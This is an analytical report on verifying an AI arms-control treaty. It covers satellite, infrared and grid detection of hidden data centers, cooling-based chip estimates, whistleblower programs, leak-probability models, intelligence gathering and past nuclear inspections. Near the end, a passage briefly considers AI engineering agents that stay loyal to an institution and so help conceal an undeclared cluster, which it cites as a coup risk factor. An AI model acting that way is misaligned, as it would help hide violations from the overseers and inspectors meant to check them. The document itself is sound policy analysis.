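A series of images can show whether an owner's statements about a known site are true. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at the 100-megawatt data center it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found that workers had not finished the foundations 18 days before the announcement, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images of the company's next site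 showed 350 megawatts of cooling.

In all three cases, the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", partly because the buildings can be too generic.

Epoch AI also learns of most data centers from news, company announcements and other databases, then uses satellite images to find their exact locations. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. It has also found sites by chance, including an Amazon site and a Microsoft site that it came across while searching for a Meta data center. These finds suggest that a systematic search would discover some sites without a tip, at least where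 the owner uses a familiar design.

### Waste heat

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling system moves outdoors. Infrared sensors can measure the temperature of roofs, cooling units and substations, even at night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared "particularly promising" for concealed data centers because the heat is hard to mask.

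Resolution is a bigger problem in infrared than in optical images. The Landsat satellites, whose images are free, measure heat in pixels 100 meters wide, so a data center may share a pixel with its neighbors. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which is enough to tell buildings apart and probably to show which parts of a site are warm.

Heat alone doesn't identify an AI data center, because steelworks, chemical plants and ordinary data centers also give off heat. Infrared is probably most useful for checking whether a site that already looks like a data center is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this, but drones need access to the airspace. The Federation of American Scientists lists satellite infrared as a subject for future research, so there is much less evidence for it than for optical images.

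### Substations and grid records

A substation's size gives a rough idea of how much electricity a site can draw. At Colossus, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one planned substation. A third substation nearby looked about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. The inference depended on a published figure for a similar substation, which a verifier might not have in a secretive country. A substation may also serve several neighbors, and its size doesn't show how much electricity a site actually uses.

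Grid records would show how much electricity a site actually uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that states could get these records through espionage, or place devices that measure activity on the grid. Analysts could then estimate a site's computation from the energy it uses. According to the paper, such coarse measurements would probably reveal only large violations. For a site with its own generators, analysts could use records of gas or diesel deliveries instead.

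National electricity totals would be of little use for finding a hidden AI cluster. The paper mentions economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high, but an AI cluster is tiny next to an economy. China uses roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1,140 gigawatts on average. An error of only 0.1% in that total would be 1,140 megawatts, nearly enough for the computing hardware in Colossus 2. A verifier would need to look for unexplained increases in the records of individual substations.

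### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's method starts with the cooling equipment because a data center has to remove roughly as much heat as the power it uses:

1. Identify the type of cooling in a sharp image, count the units and fans, and measure the fans.
2. Convert these into a cooling capacity, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. Divide by an overhead factor to get IT power, since the cooling also removes heat from lighting and power supplies.
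4. Infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.
5. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. For many chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74.

For example, a building with 100 megawatts of IT power can hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1 kilowatt each. The last step converts chips into H100e. If a company has disclosed the number of chips at a site, Epoch AI can run the calculation backwards to check the cooling estimate.

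The cooling model has done well in such checks. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It also came very close in the only other case where Epoch AI had a true value for cooling. Where Epoch AI had only another estimate, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. This fits Epoch AI's usual margin of error for IT power, which is a factor of 1.4 in about 80% of cases.

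These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing the reference data. Even accurate cooling figures don't guarantee accurate power figures. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates only 79 megawatts of IT power for each of the site's three working buildings, far below the 210.5 megawatts of cooling, perhaps because some of the cooling towers are spares.

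Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. For now, an ordinary commercial building can hold a cluster larger than Scher and Thiergart's 5,000 chips without obvious outdoor fans, the most recognizable sign of an AI data center.

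### How much of the world's computing power Epoch AI has located

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing power operating worldwide, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Coverage was 44% in September, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

More than half of the world's AI computing power is probably missing from the best public database, which is run by Epoch AI, although hardly any of the owners are hiding from satellites. The missing share doesn't measure how much a determined search would miss, because Epoch AI doesn't try to find everything. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it usually includes only sites that will use at least about 100 megawatts at full size, with a lower threshold outside the United States. An intelligence agency with more analysts and its own satellites would find more. But Epoch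 AI also uses sources that a verifier might lack, such as permits, press reports and companies' announcements about their data centers.

The 100-megawatt threshold matters more than the percentage when searching for covert facilities, because twenty sites of 6 megawatts each would all fall far below it. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller data centers could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

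### Horinger, a test on Chinese territory

The method can also be used in China, where less information is published. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings on Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The northern zone had few cooling towers, so they concluded it probably had no powerful AI chips. Modern AI servers need more cooling because they tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average. The other two zones had four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment on their roofs, enough for about 286 megawatts of IT power.

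The images also showed which buildings were running. In one, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored ghost images around them, which meant the blades were turning. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four buildings were in use and expected the fourth to open in December 2026.

Next they inferred from Huawei's estimated sales and the buildings' opening dates that almost all of the chips were Ascend 910Cs. They estimated that the buildings held about 113,000 chips, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, with about 5% of the computing power that Colossus 2 had in late November.

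The number of chips is much less certain than the power, since the highest figure in the range is almost four times the lowest. An image does not show which chips are inside or how full the racks are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts, assuming that only about 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the surrounding area. If those buildings contained the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, 170 megawatts could run about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the published range.

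The estimate is also a poor check on Huawei's production, because it relies on sales estimates to identify the chips there. If treaty inspectors added up estimates for such sites to check whether Huawei had declared all its chips, they would partly be comparing the sales estimates with themselves. They would have to enter the buildings, or at least get independent evidence about the chips.

Horinger was also public knowledge. Work began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, Huawei's own documents describe servers for training large models, and a local government announced that one building had passed its completion checks. The case is good evidence that analysts can measure a large, openly built Chinese campus from abroad, but little evidence of how they would fare with an unannounced site.

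The first building opened about 20 months after workers began clearing the land, which would give a verifier many chances to notice the project before any chips were running. Clouds would spoil some of the images, but even if 70% of satellite passes were cloudy, independently of each other, six passes in a month would have an 88% chance of producing at least one clear image.

### How much power a hidden cluster needs

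Scher and Thiergart wrote that 5,000 H100s need 6 megawatts, about as much power as 5,500 American homes use. They cited an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts each, and concluded that power use is a poor way to find a cluster this small.

The power a larger cluster needs depends heavily on how efficient its chips are. Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 500,000 H100e would need about 600 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, 500,000 H100e would need only about 220 megawatts.

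Even this understates the change, because the 2028 figure includes Google's older chips. The first building in Omaha runs 40,000 H100e on 79 megawatts, and Epoch AI projects that the fifth will run 401,000 on the same power. A site using only the newer chips could run 500,000 H100e on about 100 megawatts.

Chinese sites need much more power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts for another campus in Inner Mongolia, which probably also uses Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists only 32,000 H100e on 169 megawatts for a site with H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The table gives only IT power, so the whole site would need more.

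| Chips, as at this site | Kilowatts per H100e | 5,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei (Nvidia H20) | 5.3 | 26 MW | 530 MW | 2,640 MW |
| Huawei Horinger (mostly Ascend 910C) | 2.1 | 10 MW | 210 MW | 1,050 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 | 6 MW | 120 MW | 600 MW |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 0.84 | 4 MW | 84 MW | 420 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2028 projection | 0.44 | 2 MW | 44 MW | 220 MW |
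| Fifth Omaha building alone, 2028 projection | 0.20 | 1 MW | 20 MW | 100 MW |

A hidden cluster of Huawei 910Cs equivalent to 500,000 H100s would draw more power than San Diego. Among the data centers that Epoch AI tracks, only Colossus 2 clearly has more IT power. Export controls therefore help a verifier in one respect, because a state that has to use inefficient chips needs a larger and more visible site.

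With the newest chips, the same cluster would look like an ordinary industrial load, because a hundred megawatts would not stand out in any large industrial region. An aluminum smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year, for example, draws about 800 megawatts on average, at roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne.

Better algorithms make secret training harder to detect from its power use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If algorithms also cut the computation needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, the power needed falls by a factor of 4.8 annually. A training project that needs 600 megawatts today would need 125 megawatts after one year, 26 after two and about 5 after three. A secret project that could not get new chips would benefit only from the better algorithms and would still need about 22 megawatts after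 three years.

### New campuses and existing sites

Satellites are good at revealing change. A new campus takes years to build, and analysts have several chances to notice it as land is cleared and foundations, cooling equipment and a substation appear. Epoch AI writes that the massive chillers a large data center requires are "hard to hide". A state that built a new site for hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips would run a considerable risk of detection.

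Installing AI chips at an existing factory or military base may change the site very little, because such sites can already have large roofs, cooling, generators, guards and a strong grid connection. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily hide the difference in cooling between a cluster of 5,000 AI chips and an ordinary data center.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a country has a hidden cluster at one of 5,000 industrial and military sites with enough power to run it. If analysts wrongly flagged 5% of the other sites, they would have about 250 false alarms. Even if they had also flagged the right site, each flagged site would have only about a 0.4% chance of being the right one. Few states would accept that many inspections of their bases and factories, so verifiers would need other evidence to shorten the list.

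Satellite images may establish little about a site, as a complex under construction near Beijing shows. AsiaNews (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report on images of the 1,500-acre complex, about 30 kilometers southwest of the capital. US officials believed it would be a wartime command center at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. Some called it "Beijing Military City". The Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing* quoted Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, who saw signs of "several possible underground facilities" but said a fuller assessment would need more information.

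Webster later speculated in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex might conceal a data center for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the site is huge, with room to expand and a lake nearby for cooling. Its military purpose would explain the heavy security, and a single campus avoids the delays of training across several sites. Webster acknowledged that there was no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but added that a government running a secret program would try to hide such evidence.

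That is a weak case, because the same points apply to many large military sites. The lack of visible evidence should also count against the theory, and the more likely such evidence would be to show, the more its absence should count. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that the site has a large AI data center at 2%. If images would reveal such a center 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.4%. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, because most of it is underground, the chance falls only to 1.6%.

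A very large center would be hard to hide completely, even underground. Huawei 910Cs totaling 500,000 H100e would give off more than 1,000 megawatts of heat, and that heat and the electricity would have to cross the surface somewhere. If years of satellite images showed no sign of either, a center of that size would be unlikely. But images from above could not rule out a cluster of 5,000 H100e, because it would need only about 10 megawatts and a wartime command center would presumably have plenty of computers anyway.

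### Rules against interference and concealment

Past arms control treaties protected this kind of monitoring. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. The 1991 START treaty also let each side ask the other to display certain bombers and mobile missile launchers in the open, where satellites could photograph them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that similar commitments would make remote sensing more effective for AI by preventing interference and requiring states to exchange data.

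An AI treaty would need its own version of these rules, because China was never a party to the US–Soviet treaties and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The new rules could ban attempts to blind satellites or jam their signals, and require states to announce any new site above an agreed power level. Verifiers could then treat an unannounced site above that level as a reason for an inspection without first proving that it contained AI chips.

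A ban on concealment would be harder to write. The 1972 treaty did not require changes to normal construction practices, and a similar exemption for data centers would be very broad because Amazon already puts chips in buildings without visible fans, and many owners keep chillers or substations indoors for ordinary reasons such as noise and climate. A treaty could instead require owners of large sites to leave new cooling equipment uncovered or report its capacity, but it would probably have to exempt small sites, where a hidden cluster is hardest to recognize.

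## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services

A hidden cluster that looks like an ordinary factory from above still needs people to build, supply and run it, and any of them might reveal it. The three personnel layers in Baker and colleagues' design (whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work) rely on that possibility. Nobody has good figures for how many people would have to know about a hidden cluster, or how likely each would be to report it.

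### Who would know

Baker and colleagues list the people who would have information about an undeclared cluster:

- researchers and engineers who use it, or who alter a permitted project to cover for it
- officials who order or coordinate the violation
- workers who build, maintain and guard the site
- suppliers of chips, energy and other equipment
- specialists who design the cluster and set it up
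- finance, purchasing and legal staff
- anyone who diverts chips or breaks the locks on them

Fewer kinds of people would know that a statement about a declared project was false. They would mainly be researchers, officials and whoever deceived the monitoring equipment.

According to the paper, OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. These counts probably leave out most builders and suppliers. But the companies had no reason to keep their teams small, and a secret project that copied published methods could probably manage with fewer researchers.

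Evading verification may require rare skills. For example, if future chips have compliance locks, a state might need hardware security researchers to break them. One researcher told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 such specialists, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. A verifier could plausibly give most of them a way to report violations.

### How a whistleblower program would work

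The program that Baker and colleagues describe needs the consent of the state under inspection. They think governments might accept it because they could see it as legitimate, unlike spying. It would work roughly like this:

1. The state regularly sends relevant employees to an office near their workplace that the verifier controls. All visits last equally long, so a long conversation does not give a whistleblower away.
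2. Employees look at the parts of the state's declarations that concern their own work and tell the verifier whether they are accurate.
3. Employees who know of a violation can describe it and suggest where to look, but they may not hand over models, data or code. The two sides agree on the permitted questions in advance, and the state can ask its employees afterwards whether the verifier pressed them for more.
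4. The verifier investigates, and pays a reward if it can confirm the report independently.

The visits are in person because encrypted messages do not protect people if the state is filming them or has tampered with their computers. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, too many for the verifier to meet them all, so it would mainly see those in the most relevant jobs.

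For undeclared chips, the second step is especially useful because it can get information from people who do not know that anything is wrong. A technician might have installed servers in a building without realizing that it was secret. If the verifier showed them a list of declared sites nearby, they could point out that the building was missing.

The weak point of interviews is that the state decides whom to send. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the employees' identities against publications and social media, testing whether they know what their jobs require, and comparing the size of the group with the industry norm. An impostor might also report the deception. These checks suit known companies better than a secret project, whose staff may not belong to any organization on the verifier's list. The best lead there might be an engineer who had left a known company and had no traceable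 new job.

### Rewards, protection and false reports

Financial rewards have worked well in securities law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives the example of three people who revealed in 2016 that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The company paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A treaty might not produce fines, so its members would need to set up a reward fund.

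Money would not be enough for someone accusing their own government. Baker and colleagues therefore also mention asylum or refugee status. It would have to cover the whistleblower's family, because the state could punish relatives who stayed behind. *Verification methods* adds legal support, job protection and cooperation between countries to protect people who report across borders.

National laws could help in countries where courts are independent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends in a 2026 report that Congress protect AI whistleblowers by law. One bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover people who report legal violations or dangers to public safety and national security, but it would not protect an engineer in China.

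Rewards can also attract false reports. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. That removes the financial motive for inventing a story, but it would not deter a government. A rival could plant a report to get inspectors into a military base, and a state with something to hide could plant dozens to waste their time. If inspectors received 49 false reports for each true one, an unchecked report would have a 2% chance of being true.

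Inspectors would therefore need details they could check before visiting a site, such as an address or a delivery date. A chip's serial number would be better, because inspectors could look it up in the registry.

### Interviews and lie detectors

Interviews could reveal a violation even if nobody intends to report one. Interviewers can ask several people separately about the same building or delivery and compare the answers. People who are hiding something have to agree on a story and remember it, though a state could coach them.

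A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more powerful, but none exists. The best-known device, the polygraph, records physical responses such as breathing and heart rate while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using polygraphs to screen government employees and called it "scanty and scientifically weak".

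Even a fairly accurate lie-detection test would flag mostly honest people, because few of the people interviewed would be lying. The National Research Council explains that the number of errors depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the share of people who are deceptive. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 employees, 20 know about a hidden cluster and deny it. If the test flags 80% of the liars and 15% of the honest employees, it flags 16 liars and 297 honest people, so only about 5% of those flagged are lying. With a stricter threshold that flags 30% of liars and 2% of honest people, about 13% of those flagged are lying, but 14 of the 20 liars pass.

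Polygraphs may still discourage violations or prompt confessions. But the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* attributes the confessions to offenders who are unaware of the test's weaknesses. A government preparing its staff for treaty interviews would know about those weaknesses. The National Academies also warn that overconfidence in the test can create a false sense of security. Under a treaty, inspectors might wrongly clear a whole site because its staff had passed.

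Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse. This seems right, since a government could use the same technology to question dissidents or to find the whistleblowers the treaty relies on.

### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model shows how the number of insiders matters. If each of n insiders independently has a probability p of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is:

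*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each of 500 insiders has a 0.1% chance per year of blowing the whistle, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. It rises to 63% if all of them stay involved for two years, and falls to about 12% if the project ends after three months.

Nobody has measured p for secret AI projects. The closest published estimates come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which used three American scandals to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated the smallest p consistent with that assumption.

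| Case | People counted as insiders | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

All three estimates are far below 0.1%. The next table puts the lowest and highest into the simple model, with 0.1% for comparison.

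| Insiders | p = 0.0004% | p = 0.0245% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 12% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 71% | 99% |

(Grimes's own formula is slightly different. It never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know, so it understates the risk for large groups.)

The result depends heavily on p. Up to about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure at the lowest rate, but only about 42 could at the highest.

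### Problems with the historical estimates

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light. Nobody knows how many others are still secret, and including them would lower the estimate of p.

Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions as insiders. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,000 knew, p would be 30 times higher. This error biases the estimate in the opposite direction from the first, so the true rate could be well above or below Grimes's figures. Grimes acknowledges both problems and chose high staff numbers to get a low estimate of p.

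Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's criticism that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in them. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, discovered misconduct by other staff in the FBI's laboratory. This is encouraging for a verifier, because guards, accountants and colleagues in the next office may matter as much as the project's own engineers. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors between 1992 and 1997, with little effect, so an employee who finds a hidden cluster would need somewhere to report it outside the chain of command.

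Two limits are particularly important for AI. First, a secret may only have to last for a short time. Hagen notes that many conspiracies succeed even though they later become public, and a state that trained a forbidden model would still have it after someone exposed the project. Second, Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments about leaks do not rule out small conspiracies that never need new members, which might include a team of 50 in an existing building.

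All three scandals also took place in the United States, where people can take a story to the press. Leak rates from these cases are probably too high for a state that controls its newspapers and punishes leakers severely, unless a treaty gave people a safe way to report.

### Why insiders do not act independently

The simple model assumes that each insider decides independently. A later paper that uses Grimes's model, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states the same assumption explicitly. The assumption would almost certainly be false in a secret state project, because the same security service would choose, watch and threaten all the insiders.

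Suppose there is a 90% chance that security is tight and each insider's chance of reporting, p, is 0.01%, and a 10% chance that security is poor and p is 0.91%. The average p is still 0.1%. With 500 insiders, the chance of at least one report is about 5% if security is tight and 99% if it is poor. That gives 14% overall, compared with 39% if p were 0.1% in both cases. Adding insiders raises the chance of a report much less when they all work under the same conditions.

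Selection further lowers the chance that someone will report a hidden project. A government can choose people with a record of loyalty and leave out anyone who seems doubtful, so the average engineer's willingness to report is a poor guide to how people on the project will behave.

Compartmentalizing the work reduces the number of people who understand it. If only 40 of the 500 know that the cluster is undeclared, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 4%. The declaration checks in Baker and colleagues' program could enable some of the other 460 to report it too, since they would only have to notice that a building was missing from a list.

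If the state catches one person trying to contact a verifier, everyone else may become less willing to try. The compulsory visits help because a whistleblower does nothing visibly different from colleagues, but employees would have to trust that the office was secure.

A report also has to reach the verifier and convince it. If only a quarter of reports did both, the original 39% would fall to about 12%. Even an insider's statement may leave a question unresolved when nobody can confirm it, as Hagen's examples of disputed confessions show, including one by a former CIA officer about the Kennedy assassination.

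### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can recruit human sources, intercept communications and break into computer systems, so they do not have to wait for a whistleblower to come forward. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience. If an international inspectorate could spy, its members would face a new intelligence risk.

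IFP recommends that US agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring" to help find the large unreported data centers that technical checks miss. The agencies would try to learn where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and what they use it for. They would combine human sources and intercepted communications with satellite images, infrared sensing and supply-chain records, much as they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

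IFP also thinks governments might want an agreement before the verification hardware is ready. Intelligence agencies would then probably have to do much of the work of certifying compliance, including at declared sites.

A separate recommendation lists intelligence targets in China: regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders, the laboratories' computer systems, IT service companies and semiconductor companies. The NSA, CIA and FBI would run a joint team and hire outside AI specialists to help interpret the intelligence it collected. Semiconductor companies look like the most valuable targets for finding undeclared chips. A secret project could avoid the well-known laboratories but would still need chips, and someone at a packaging plant might know of output missing from the official accounts.

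It is hard to say how well intelligence agencies would detect hidden data centers, since they keep both their successes and failures secret and no detection rate is public.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap, flood the world with disinformation and perhaps make electronic communications less secure. But Mulligan also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate, which would make human sources harder to run in the countries where a verifier most needs them.

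IFP wants American AI companies to divide up sensitive information, watch their premises more closely and mislead foreign spies. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they would also make it harder for China to discover an American violation. A treaty would have to guarantee private interviews with staff, or each side's security measures would undermine the other's ability to check compliance.

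### Why secret evidence is hard to share

An intelligence agency that shares its evidence with other countries may lose the source. Suppose it intercepts a call about a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips. If it plays the recording to other governments, the suspected state could work out which line was insecure and stop using it. If the information came from a person, sharing the details could get that person arrested or killed. But if the agency shares only its conclusion, the other governments have to trust a service whose own country might benefit from the accusation.

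Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. The United States would have good reason to look for Chinese violations, and China for American ones. This is a good reason to expect that someone would be looking, but a rival also has a motive to exaggerate, so its accusations might not be accurate. Neither country would be likely to report its own hidden chips, and either might stay quiet about an ally's.

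An international inspectorate would depend on its members for intelligence, even if it might seem more neutral. As a compromise for interviews, Baker and colleagues propose a national verification office that employs citizens of third countries. These interviewers could vouch for what they heard in person, but not for an intercepted call.

Secret evidence is probably most useful for deciding where to inspect. If inspectors found undeclared chips, every party could examine the serial numbers, and the accusation would no longer depend on the original source. The intelligence agency would still take a risk, because a very precise tip might reveal its source. The agency might wait for a second source or make the tip vaguer, and either choice would give the state more time.

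### When AI agents replace the people who might talk

All these methods become weaker if a project needs fewer people. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could take over much of the engineering and research. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have since taken on more of this work. IFP reports that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. It also cites a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

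How much automation reduces the chance of a leak depends on who remains. Suppose a project has 300 researchers and engineers and 200 other insiders. If AI replaces all but 10 of the researchers and engineers, 210 people still know about the project. If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year falls from 39% to about 19%. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still lead the organization, build and maintain data centers, and perhaps oversee the AI systems. Verifiers would therefore have to pay more attention to electricians, technicians and suppliers, whose work is harder to automate.

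AI systems that do engineering work also need chips to run on. A project with only 5,000 chips would have to divide them between running those systems and training its model. It could use an outside AI service for the engineering instead, but the provider might notice.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this training, but the people who did so would then know about the violation and might report it themselves. The AI engineers would also not report a hidden cluster if they were loyal to the leaders of the institution running it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats this kind of loyalty in AI systems as a risk factor for a seizure of power.

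## Inspections and the record of finding secret weapons programs

A tip about a hidden cluster is most useful if inspectors can visit the location. In nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, routine visits to declared sites have rarely, if ever, led inspectors to a large secret site. Leads have come instead from intelligence agencies, defectors, wars and changes of government, often after years of concealment.

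| Program | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it | What inspectors could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | About nine years, until 1991 | Defeat in war, then searches guided by intelligence | Search almost anywhere and destroy equipment |
| Iran, Natanz | Work began in 1985; the site became public in 2002 | Intelligence agencies and an exiled opposition group | Take samples and inspect regularly |
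| Iran, Fordow | At least two years, until 2009 | Western intelligence | Inspect regularly until the attacks of 2025 |
| Syria, reactor at Al Kibar | About six years, until 2007 | Intelligence, followed by an Israeli air strike | Visit the cleared site once |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | About 15 years, until 1989 | A defector | Nothing under the treaty; a few negotiated visits |
| Syria, chemical weapons | More than 12 years, until 2026 | A change of government | Destroy weapons and study documents |

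### Iraq's second program

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research center twice a year, but according to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, they covered not much more than a quarter of the site. Outsiders also underestimated the rest of the program. Estimates before the 1991 Gulf War suggested that Iraq was at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb (Hirsch, 2004).

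After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programs and admit inspectors. Thorne, who led one of the teams, describes how the search developed:

1. In May 1991 the first team found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. Iraq said that its Tarmiya site made transformers, but the site's huge electrical supply and many identical distribution cabinets did not fit that use.
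2. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for electromagnetic enrichment, a method of concentrating the uranium that bombs need.
3. Guards kept the second team out of a military camp for three days, and the magnets disappeared. When inspectors learned where the magnets had gone, they arrived at another camp without warning. From a water tower they saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit, and two of them chased it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles.
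4. In July, under growing pressure from the Security Council, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

The uranium had never been in Iraq's accounts, so checking those accounts could not have shown that it was missing.

*Iraq's fulfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, lists 34 IAEA teams, 573 inspections and 5,057 person-days of work by July 1997. The inspectors destroyed the main buildings and equipment of Iraq's nuclear program, though the Federation of American Scientists notes that Iraq kept understating what it had achieved. The inspections did not convince the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq had revived the program. American search teams then found that it had not.

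The inspectors had these powers because Iraq had lost a war. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would have only the powers that the United States and China agreed to give them.

### Iran and Syria

An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Baker finds persuasive the claim that American intelligence had told the IAEA about it earlier. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because the rules it followed required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a similar rule for AI, a state could legally keep a data center secret while building and equipping it, until shortly before the chips arrived. The duty to declare should therefore begin with construction.

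Fordow was smaller and better protected. Iran built it in tunnels under a mountain, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, shortly before Western governments announced that they had found it. Baker cites a press report that Iran disclosed the site only after learning that it had been found.

The IAEA inspected both plants for years, but only with Iran's consent. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the damaged ones. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and it told Iran at the end of July that this check was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). In January 2026, according to a later IAEA (2026) report, the agency warned that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and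 access.

Inspectors may have little left to examine by the time they reach a secret site, as at Syria's Al Kibar reactor. Israel bombed the reactor building in September 2007, and Western agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only afterwards. Syria cleared the site and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. The inspectors found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain.

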